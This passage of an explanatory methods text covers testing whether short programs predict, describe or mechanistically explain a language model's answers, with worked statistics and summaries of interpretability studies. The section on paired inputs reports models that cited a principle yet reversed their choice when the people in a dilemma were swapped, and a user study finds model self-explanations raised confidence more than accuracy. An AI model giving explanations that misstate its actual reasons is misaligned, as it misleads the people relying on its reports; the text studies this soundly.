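For an `r` of 68%, the range is 68% to 80%. To narrow it, the analyst could run 50 of her questions 20 times each. For each question, she should find the usual answer in ten runs and count how often it appears in the other ten, because counting it in the same runs makes the model look more consistent than it is. For example, if she tossed a fair coin three times, the side that came up more often would account for 75% of the tosses on average.

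The agreement rate is more meaningful when measured against the base rate and the ceiling. If a constant answer scores 65%, the program scores 76% and the ceiling is 80%, the program has covered 11 of the 15 percentage points between the base rate and the ceiling, or 73%.

### The best of many programs

A search that tries many programs will usually find one that was lucky on the test inputs. If 100 programs each agree with the model 80% of the time in the long run but make their mistakes on different inputs, the best of them will score about 89% on average on a test of 100 inputs. On new inputs, it will drop back to 80%. The inflation is smaller if the programs share most of their code, because they then tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

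The remedy is to choose the program on one set of inputs and measure its agreement rate on a final set that nobody has used. At an agreement rate of 80%, a final set of 100 inputs gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 inputs give about 4. The analyst can use this set only once. If she looks at the mistakes, improves the program and tests it on the same inputs again, she is again choosing the best of several programs on the same inputs she uses to measure agreement.

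The same applies when researchers choose from a library of programs. Hayes and colleagues ranked the candidate programs for each attention head by the same overlap score they used for evaluation. Rescoring the chosen programs on stories not used to choose them would show how much of the improvement was due to luck.

### Reworded prompts, reordered options and rare cases

Testing on a final set drawn from the same source as the earlier inputs shows only that the program works on inputs of that kind. The analyst may also want to know whether the program still works when somebody edits the prompt.

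Her program reads only the customer's message, so its output stays the same when she rewords the instructions to the model. Suppose the program agreed with the model on 90% of messages, and the model changes its answer on 25% of them under the new wording. The new agreement rate could range from 65%, if every change affects a message on which they agreed, to 85%, if the changes turn all of the earlier disagreements into agreements. She should also run the old wording again, because some answers would change even under the same wording.

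A model's sensitivity to the order of the options sets a similar limit on a program's accuracy. If the model picks the same item in both orders for 80% of pairs, a program that ignores order can match at most 90% of its answers, because it can be right both times on those pairs but only once on each of the others.

Rare cases need their own sample. If 2% of messages mention a lawyer, a random set of 200 contains about four of them, and a program that gets all four wrong lowers its agreement rate by only two percentage points. Getting all four right would prove little, since a program that is wrong on half of such messages would still do so one time in 16. With 100 messages that mention a lawyer, an analyst could measure the agreement rate for that group and report it separately.

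### Pairs that differ in one feature

A program also predicts which changes to an input will change the model's answer. To test a price limit of $150,000, the analyst could write 50 pairs of descriptions of a house that meets every other condition and costs $145,000 in one description and $155,000 in the other. The program predicts that the model's answer will differ within each pair. She also needs 50 control pairs, priced at $125,000 and $135,000, for which the program predicts the same answer. If the model's answer changes in 31 of the test pairs and 4 of the control pairs, price matters more around the limit than below it, but the program is still wrong about 19 of the test pairs.

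Such pairs can show that a rule fits one answer but fails on the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A program written from the stated principle would have predicted only the first choice correctly.

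Changing one feature at a time can miss rules in which features interact, and artificial edits can produce inputs that would never occur, such as a medically impossible patient record. The same study therefore paired real records that differed in at most two features.

Pairs of inputs are most useful when two explanations fit all the existing answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a machine translation system whose treatment of gender could depend on gender directly or on profession as a proxy. Both explanations reproduce the existing translations, so only new inputs on which they predict different outputs can show which one to rely on when fixing the system.

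### Close matches that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Two studies with small transformers measured how far agreement on familiar inputs carries over to unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with simplified versions of themselves. Researchers use these simplified versions, much as they use programs, to get an account of the model that a person can follow.

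The transformers had two layers, each with one attention head. They learned to continue strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The test was to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten places back. The researchers then simplified the numbers that the second head compares to determine where to attend, for example by keeping only the four directions in which they varied most.

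On strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, this version gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the two differed considerably. The original was still almost always right, so predictions based on the simplified version would have been too pessimistic. Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, matched the original on new patterns. With deeper nesting, it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right, so predictions based on it would have been too optimistic.

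Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on Java with deeper nesting. The worst case was a simplified head that appeared to be an induction head, which copies text from earlier in the input. When the next character belonged to a name that had already appeared, the simplified version matched 75% of the original's correct predictions in Java and as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages.

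The researchers had calculated the simplifications from familiar data, so they could easily lose details that mattered only for other data. A program could lose details in the same way. If no message in the analyst's sample mentions a lawyer, a search that rewards short code will delete the line about lawyers.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, deliberately using only examples on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()))`, but only the counting rule accepts `())(`.

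All 270 models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so a program for either rule would have agreed with each model on at least 99% of those strings. On 1,000 strings for which the two rules give different answers, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the ones that a model should reject.

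Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its behaviour on familiar strings alone. They looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head. For a similar head in 79 models that turned English statements into questions, these figures were 76% and 85%.

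They compared this with predictions based only on training settings, such as the number of layers. The score was the chance of ranking a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Basis of prediction | Models kept back at random | Models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 95% | 54% |
| Attention heads | 85% | 73% |

A random held-out set would have favoured the method that fails under new conditions. An analyst who expects her inputs to change should therefore hold out both a random sample and whole groups of inputs, such as all messages from one country or one month.

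Li and colleagues also forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one kind of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule more often. The presence of these heads had therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads made it do so less often.

### Whether readers predict the model better

A computer can run a program exactly, but a person may misread a condition or forget it. If the program is meant to help people predict the model's behaviour, the analyst has to test how well people predict with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two such tests. In forward simulation, a reader predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

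Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the second kind of test with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, which has since been superseded. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's prose explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the question a second time.

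The results depended heavily on how the researchers altered the question. For questions with added facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. For questions that reversed an assumption in the original, it rose only from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing.

Baer and colleagues varied the quality of the explanation itself. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would sort curves into two classes. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew that the class depended on a single peak or valley. A highlighted region was supposed to show where it was, and its overlap with the right place varied by group:

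| Overlap with the right place | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the explanations that were 70% right were almost useless. Even with perfect highlights, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern, which is a reason to ask readers for a description as well as predictions. These thresholds are based on overlap rather than an agreement rate, so they may not apply to programs.

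Decision trees are closer to programs. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people study a small neural network that judged wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Participants saw a decision tree, a list of weights for the attributes, or both. Weights helped most with wines, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. People predicted the network's answers less accurately when they had to recall a tree than when they could read it, but recalling weights did not reduce their accuracy. They also found it harder to alter an input to change the network's answer than to predict an answer. An analyst should therefore test readers both with the program in front of them and from memory.

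In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared prose with a small structured language for describing features inside the language models GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In this language, a politician's surname after a title is written `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as prose and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two prose methods. A user study found that they helped people form accurate expectations of the features. But predicting when one feature is active is a narrower task than predicting a model's answers. Gajcin and colleagues tested rules for a model's answers, but with only 18 readers, and found no clear difference between two kinds of rule.

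People also use explanations for purposes other than predicting a model's outputs. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents a user study on whether evidence and explanations help people validate a model's fact-checking verdicts.

Researchers often replace human readers with language models, which are cheaper. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used five of them to predict the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of related questions. It measured how much of the possible improvement the models' explanations delivered:

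```
normalised gain  =  (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)
```

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's volunteers, though the questions and models were different. The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, and each model answered each question only once. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the normalised gain is 27%, but if noise limits accuracy to 90%, the same increase is 40% of the possible improvement.

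Language models are a doubtful substitute for human readers. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model made the same prediction as the human readers only about 60% of the time. Poché and colleagues replaced label names with codes such as "Class_1" to prevent guessing, but the highest-scoring explanations revealed which name each code stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

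For the support program, the analyst could give one group of colleagues the code and another group 20 labelled messages, then ask both to predict the model's labels for new messages. If the program's labels match the model's 92% of the time, following the code perfectly would give 92% accuracy. If the group with the code is right 81% of the time and the other group 75%, the code has helped by 6 points out of a possible 17. The other 11 points are lost because readers don't follow the code perfectly, so a clearer program might help more than a more accurate one.

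| Test | Failure it detects | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer, correct answer and unrelated model | High agreement that needs no knowledge of the target | Each baseline, kappa, and agreement for each label |
| Repeated runs | Counting the model's variation as program errors | Noise ceiling and number of runs |
| Final untouched set | A lucky choice among many programs | Number of programs tried, final score and margin of error |
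| New wordings and orders | A program that holds for only one prompt | Lowest score and share of answers that changed |
| Rare or unfamiliar groups | Failures hidden by the average | Score and number of inputs for each group |
| Pairs differing in one feature | A condition that doesn't affect the model | Switches in test pairs and control pairs |
| Human readers | A program that people can't use | Accuracy and confidence with and without the program |

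## What a matching program shows about the model

Suppose an analyst asks a language model which years are leap years and finds that a one-line program gives the same answer every time:

```python
def every_fourth(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

She could then make any of these claims:

- The program predicts the model's answers for years like the ones she tried.
- The program states the rule that the model follows. If so, it should also work for other years, and the answer should depend on whether four divides the year.
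- The program describes the computation inside the model. Some part of the model would then have to work out the remainder after dividing by four.

A high agreement rate on held-out inputs is enough to support the claim that a program predicts a model's answers. To claim that the program captures the model's rule, a researcher also needs to test inputs on which other plausible programs give different answers, including some outside the original range. The claim that the model computes its answers the way the program does requires experiments on the model's activations. Researchers who fit programs to answers alone often don't make this last claim. For example, those who studied rock-paper-scissors called their programs hypotheses.

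### Agreement on a range and agreement everywhere

The Gregorian calendar has no leap day in century years unless 400 divides them:

```python
def gregorian(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The two programs agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. Even if the analyst tested all 199 years, she couldn't tell which program describes the model better. She has to ask about 1900 or 2100. If the model answers that 2100 is not a leap year, `every_fourth` is not its rule, although the program still correctly predicts all the model's answers for 1901 to 2099.

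Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning the evidence fits more than one theory. A single probe can't remove it, because someone can always write a third program that gives the right answer for 2100 and differs elsewhere. But a rule becomes more credible each time it passes a probe that a plausible rival would fail.

Probes are no help when two programs agree on every input, as the two pupils' faulty ways of adding did. These two check whether a list contains each whole number from 1 up to its own length exactly once:

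```python
def by_sorting(xs):
    return sorted(xs) == list(range(1, len(xs) + 1))

def by_counting(xs):
    return all(xs.count(i) == 1 for i in range(1, len(xs) + 1))
```

Two programs can both check whether a list contains each number from 1 to its length exactly once, but use different steps. One sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the other does the check without sorting. Even if both programs match a model's answers, at most one of them can describe the model's steps.

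In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used this task to test a way of telling whether two networks work alike. They built six transformers by hand for lists of ten numbers. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures but the same method, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

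The test checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the two networks' activations are indistinguishable and near 0 if they are always distinguishable. Pairs of networks that sorted by different methods scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorter and a duplicate finder scored 0.01.

They also tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Other researchers had already found, by analysing the models' components, that the two families do this differently. The average score was 0.13 between models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 between models within each family.

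In principle, an analyst could turn her program into a transformer and compare that transformer with the target model in this way. But Sun and Toneva compared their hand-built networks only with one another. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they also relied on the earlier analyses to know which components the task doesn't use.

### Several explanations of one network

One might expect that a complete record of a network's activations would settle how it computes its answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to examine every candidate explanation. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to calculate this, including:

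```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

One study tested the two main strategies of mechanistic research. The first is to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each of its neurons does. This produced 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The second is to start with a formula and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. The study tested two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

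Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000.

These totals exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants a readable program. Many of the explanations put the same formula in different neurons, and some of the circuits probably differ only by a connection that hardly matters. But two different formulas passed the same strict test in one network, so it was unclear which steps the network used as well as where it carried them out. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four. The same effect might reduce the number of explanations for language models, which learn many tasks.

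Similar results have since appeared in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different components that do the same job in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their values from a question about the first step usually made the model answer "France".

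The 12 neurons shifted the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each shift the answer alone. A researcher who had found only one group might have concluded that the intermediate answer was stored there. Such pairs of groups were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

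Yavuz also shows that an experiment on activations can easily mislead. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the values of the same 12 neurons with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so although the preference depended on them, they seemed to carry no information about the particular city.

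### Matches that come from the mapping

A stricter test swaps one intermediate value at a time. For example, given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a program might first record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then return the other name. If we replace the recorded value with the one from a text where the first person gives, the program will return "Kristi" instead of "Juana". If the program describes the model's computation, making the same swap in the model's activations should also change its answer to "Kristi". Researchers report the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the program's.

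It is hard to know which activations correspond to the recorded value. Researchers usually train a mapping from the activations to the program's variables, which can be simple or very flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on the mapping's flexibility, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof needs a few assumptions, chiefly that every layer retains all the information in the input and can lead to every possible output.

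If the mapping between a program and a model's activations is flexible enough, the two can match even when the model doesn't carry out the program's steps. Roughly, the mapping can recover the whole input from the activations, carry out those steps itself, and choose new activations that lead to the required answer.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The swaps worked 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, didn't come close to a perfect match until the 410-million-parameter model had finished training.

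Anyone who reports such a match should therefore repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy matches as well, the result is not evidence of what the model learned. Researchers can also test the mapping on new words. When Sutter and colleagues used names that the mapping hadn't seen in training, the swaps usually failed. They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly, but know of no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be in other cases.

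### Five laws of gravity

The models discussed so far might each have had a compact rule, even if the evidence couldn't identify it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a network that predicts very well without seeming to have one. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

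Newton's law of gravitation would be a compact explanation of this success. To see whether the network had learned anything like it, the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions. With `m1` and `m2` as the two masses and `r` as the distance between them, three of the five results were:

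```
Newton's law    m1 × m2 / r²

Sample 2        cos(cos(2.19 × m1))
Sample 4        sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)
Sample 5        cos(cos(e^m2))
```

All five formulas were wrong, no two were alike, and three left out the distance altogether.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law all five times, so it can find a short formula when the predictions follow one. If the transformer's force predictions had consistently followed some other short formula, even a wrong one, the search should have kept returning it. Instead, the formula changed whenever the sample changed. This is evidence that no single short formula describes the transformer's force predictions, at least among formulas built from the operations the search allowed.

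In the test by Vafa and colleagues, the same network made all the predictions, and only the choice of test points varied. They write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but perhaps no short formula fits its predictions well, and the search returns whichever one happens to fit a given sample best. An analyst can run the same check on a program by repeating the search on several random samples of the model's answers. If the program's conditions change each time, she shouldn't present any of the programs found as the model's rule.

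A second experiment used the board game Othello, in which the legal moves depend on the position of every piece. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained such a network to output the board, it often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. It seemed to keep only as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move, so a program that tracks the whole board may be a worse explanation of the network than its high rate of legal moves suggests.

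The orbit result may depend on how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this poorly, so it could hardly calculate distances.

Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Transformers given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces, as Newton did. The orbits in this experiment were simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, but the results show that networks can learn compact rules for orbits and that two networks can predict the same orbits using different computations.

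A language model may also use several methods for what a person would call a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits identified on one variant of a task could work badly on another. In that case, a single program might describe the model's behaviour across the task but not its computation.

### Is the shortest program the best guess?

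When several programs fit the same behaviour, researchers usually prefer the shortest. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) defend this with Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, which gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Under this theory, the total expected prediction error stays below a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for the true process.

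A simpler argument comes from counting. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits. If a model answered 40 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that any of these programs would match all 40 answers is about one in 500,000, so luck is a poor explanation when one does. But there are so many 60-bit programs that some would almost certainly match any 40 answers.

This is a good reason to expect a short program to keep predicting the model's answers on similar inputs, but a much weaker reason to think that the model uses the same rule. For the years 1901 to 2099, the shortest program that identifies leap years is `every_fourth`, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably read about the exception for century years.

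A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, as it did for the essay prize rule. With a built-in `is_leap` operation, the full Gregorian rule would be shorter than `every_fourth`. The search can also favour short programs, as the grid puzzle search did by never adding lines. And if a language model proposes the programs, it will tend to propose ones that resemble code it was trained on.

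Jha and colleagues report that shorter programs predicted behaviour better in their experiments. They did not score length directly, but their method gives each program a prior probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, so longer programs will usually get less weight. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between competing explanations. They ask whether we should dismiss an explanation because it has one more node than an entirely different one.

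The counting argument works only if the analyst chooses the language before she sees the answers. Otherwise she could add an operation that makes her favourite program short. She can repeat the search in a second language, using a different model to generate the programs. If the same conditions appear again, they are less likely to be an artefact of one set-up.

### Keeping several programs

Instead of choosing one program, an analyst can keep all the plausible ones and weight them by how well they fit. Jha and colleagues do this with ROTE, a method for predicting what a person or an artificial agent will do next. A language model watches the agent's actions and writes up to 30 Python programs that might produce them. Each program then gets a weight, known as its posterior probability:

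```
weight of program   ∝   prior × P(a1 | o1) × P(a2 | o2) × ... × P(at | ot)

P(a | o)  =  1 - ε                  if the program chooses action a in situation o
             ε / (actions - 1)      if it chooses another action
```

The symbol `∝` means the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The small number `ε` allows for mistakes, so one wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a program. ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the programs.

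When the evidence can't separate two programs, the formula leaves their relative weights unchanged. Suppose the leap-year analyst gives `gregorian` a prior of 0.7 and `every_fourth` 0.3. After all 199 answers from 1901 to 2099, the weights are still 0.7 and 0.3, because both programs made the same predictions. For 2100 the programs disagree, and the vote splits about 70% to 30%. A single program would have given one answer with no sign of doubt, but from the split she can see that she doesn't know which answer to expect and that 2100 is a good year to ask about.

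When programs make different predictions, their weights change fast. With six possible actions and an `ε` of 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. If two programs have equal priors, one that gets 18 of 20 actions right ends up with 45 times the weight of one that gets 17.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents walk around and carry coloured blocks. The agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls, and ten people also played their own versions of the scripts. A third test used agents run by language models in Partnr, a simulator of household chores. For comparison, a language model predicted the actions without writing a program.

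| Target | What was predicted | ROTE | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | Next ten moves | 52% | 34% |
| Human players | Next ten moves | 33% | 18% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr | Next tool used | 54% | 33% |

Three small and now outdated models wrote the programs or made the predictions: DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the best result for each method. This favours ROTE, which had up to 12 combinations of model and prompt while direct prediction had three, but the gaps between their results are large. With six possible moves, guessing would score 17%, so direct prediction of the human players was hardly better than chance. People who tried to predict the human players' next moves did about as well as ROTE.

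ROTE's programs also worked, though less accurately, when the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new layout without updating the weights. This is better evidence that the programs capture an agent's rule than accuracy in the original layout is, because there a program could rely on the position of a particular wall.

ROTE's predictions were about equally accurate whether it used the best program alone, the best ten or all 30. Jha and colleagues suggest that this is partly because unlikely programs soon have almost no weight. Keeping several programs would instead help an analyst know when to doubt a prediction, provided she can trust the weights. She could test them on held-out inputs by checking whether predictions with about 70% of the weight are right about 70% of the time.

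The weights also can't make up for a program missing from the set. In one published example, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's movements as essentially random exploration. If all 30 programs had been based on that description, one of them would still have received the most weight. The language model can also propose many versions of one idea, which makes the set look more certain than it should.

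### When predicting the answers is enough

Many audits don't need a claim about the model's computation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network, even if other explanations fit equally well. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model that screens rental applications rejects people who mention a disability. The model's answers affect applicants in the same way whichever neurons produced them, and outside auditors often can't see the activations anyway.

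A program reduces thousands of decisions to a few conditions that the auditor can test. If one condition rejects applications that mention a wheelchair, she can test it with pairs of applications that differ only in that detail. If the model decides the two applications in a pair differently, that is evidence of unequal treatment, whether or not the rest of the program is right. If two programs agree on every application that the model will ever receive, she doesn't need to choose between them.

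But the auditor does need to know which applications the model will receive, because the program may fail on unfamiliar ones, just as `every_fourth` fails in 2100. If the landlord replaces the model with a newer version, she will also have to run her tests again. This is fairly easy, since she already has the program and the pairs of applications.

Even a program that agrees with the model on every application doesn't identify which neurons the developer would need to change to remove the fault. Yavuz's results suggest that a second group of neurons may be able to produce the same answer, so after the change the auditor should repeat the paired applications, including some that mention a disability in words she hasn't used before.

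## Why everyday behaviour resists short programs

Several programs may fit a model's answers equally well, but on everyday tasks the usual problem is that analysts find no short program that fits closely. Either the search missed one or none exists. An analyst who knows which is true can decide whether to keep searching or to accept a longer program, more exceptions or a narrower claim.

### Telling a failed search from a missing program

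A search can miss a short program even when one exists. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 hidden rules, such as whether a string reads the same backwards or whether a number is prime. A language model saw 100 labelled examples of a rule and wrote up to five Python programs, and the method kept the one that did best on 100 further examples. With software tools, GPT-5-Thinking found programs that were 100% accurate on new inputs for 10 of the 13 rules, but without tools it did so for only one. The rules were the same both times, so the low scores without tools came from the search.

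A few lines of Python can calculate one of the rules, yet none of the methods tested scored above 54% on it, where guessing scores 50%. The rule depends on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data so thoroughly that the result looks random. Someone who didn't know the rule would see no pattern in the labels and might conclude that no short program existed.

An analyst who can't find a short program for a behaviour may wrongly conclude that none exists, and no general method can rule out this mistake. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can calculate it for all data, as Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The KoLMogorov Test*. Finding a short program proves that one exists, but a failed search is only evidence that there is none.

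She can make that evidence stronger by repeating the search with larger budgets and different limits on program length. Here are invented agreement rates on held-out inputs for two tasks:

| Most rules allowed | Task A, 1,000 candidates | Task A, 100,000 candidates | Task B, 1,000 candidates | Task B, 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 94% | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 58% | 95% | 46% | 53% |
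| 1,000 | 58% | 95% | 50% | 74% |

For task A, the smaller search missed a good ten-rule program. For task B, a search 100 times larger barely improved the ten-rule program, while longer programs kept doing better. This suggests that the behaviour in task B needs many rules, at least in the language chosen for the programs. If neither more searching nor more rules had helped, the likely cause would have been missing features or a low noise ceiling.

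She can again test the search on hidden programs she has planted, this time some with ten rules and some with 1,000. The planted programs shouldn't resemble the search's training data too closely. Yoran and colleagues trained small models on a million planted programs that each produce a sequence of numbers. The trained models compressed new sequences from planted programs better than much larger models did, but they did poorly on real text, audio and DNA.

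Programs can also be compared with an ordinary classifier trained on the same features. If the classifier predicts 95% of the model's answers and the best program only 75%, the features contain enough information and the problem is the program. Singhal and colleagues compared their method with six standard ones on five real data sets, such as census records labelled by income. Their programs were 71 to 92% accurate, always within two percentage points of the best standard method. When such different methods reach similar scores, the data is more likely to be what limits accuracy. There may be too few examples, or the recorded features may not determine the answer.

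### Counting the cost of exceptions

A longer program usually has fewer exceptions, so we need a way to decide when the extra length is worthwhile. Two-part description length measures both in bits:

```
description length  =  bits to write the program  +  bits to list its exceptions
```

Suppose the support analyst wants a complete record of the model's labels for her 200 messages. A program that always returns "not urgent" has 30 exceptions, and identifying them among the 200 messages takes about 118 bits. Her keyword program has 16 exceptions, which take about 77 bits, or 41 fewer. But the phrases "outage" and "log in" alone take about 57 bits to write, at 4.75 bits for each letter or space, so using the keywords makes the whole record longer. On 2,000 messages with the same error rates, the keywords would shorten the list of exceptions by about 415 bits, far more than they would add to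 the program.

A rule therefore has to apply often enough to pay for itself, and many rules behind everyday behaviour may be too rare. Imagine a model whose answers come from 10,000 small rules. Each case falls under one rule, and a rule's share of cases is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common rule covers a tenth as many cases as the first. Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern. Then:

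```
share covered by the top k rules  =  (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10,000)
```

| Rules in the program | Share of cases covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 3,760 | 90% |

Beyond the first few rules, each doubling of the program's length covers only about 7 percentage points more cases. Rare rules are also hard to discover. The rule ranked 1,000th covers about one case in 9,800, so an analyst would need about 29,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

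Suppose each rule takes 60 bits to write and each exception takes 10. A rule then shortens the description if it covers more than six recorded cases. The shortest description of 10,000 cases uses about 170 rules and covers 58% of the cases with them. For 100,000 cases, it uses about 1,700 rules, which cover 82%. This behaviour therefore has no single best program length, because a longer record makes more rules worth including.

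### Evidence that models combine many small rules

Some of the best evidence for such collections of rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four now-superseded models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model produces the right answer, 158, because many neurons each make it slightly more likely.

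The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums that type applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. But the 91% depends on a fairly loose standard, because the researchers defined the types after looking at the neurons and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with the expected sums was above 60%.

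This finding is about mechanism, and the behaviour may still have a short program. When the model is right, `a - b` predicts its answer perfectly, so only its mistakes need a longer program. Slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected too few to apply to the wrong ones. The rules gave the correct answer less support in total on the sums it got wrong. A program that lists the rules without their exact strengths would therefore miss many of the mistakes.

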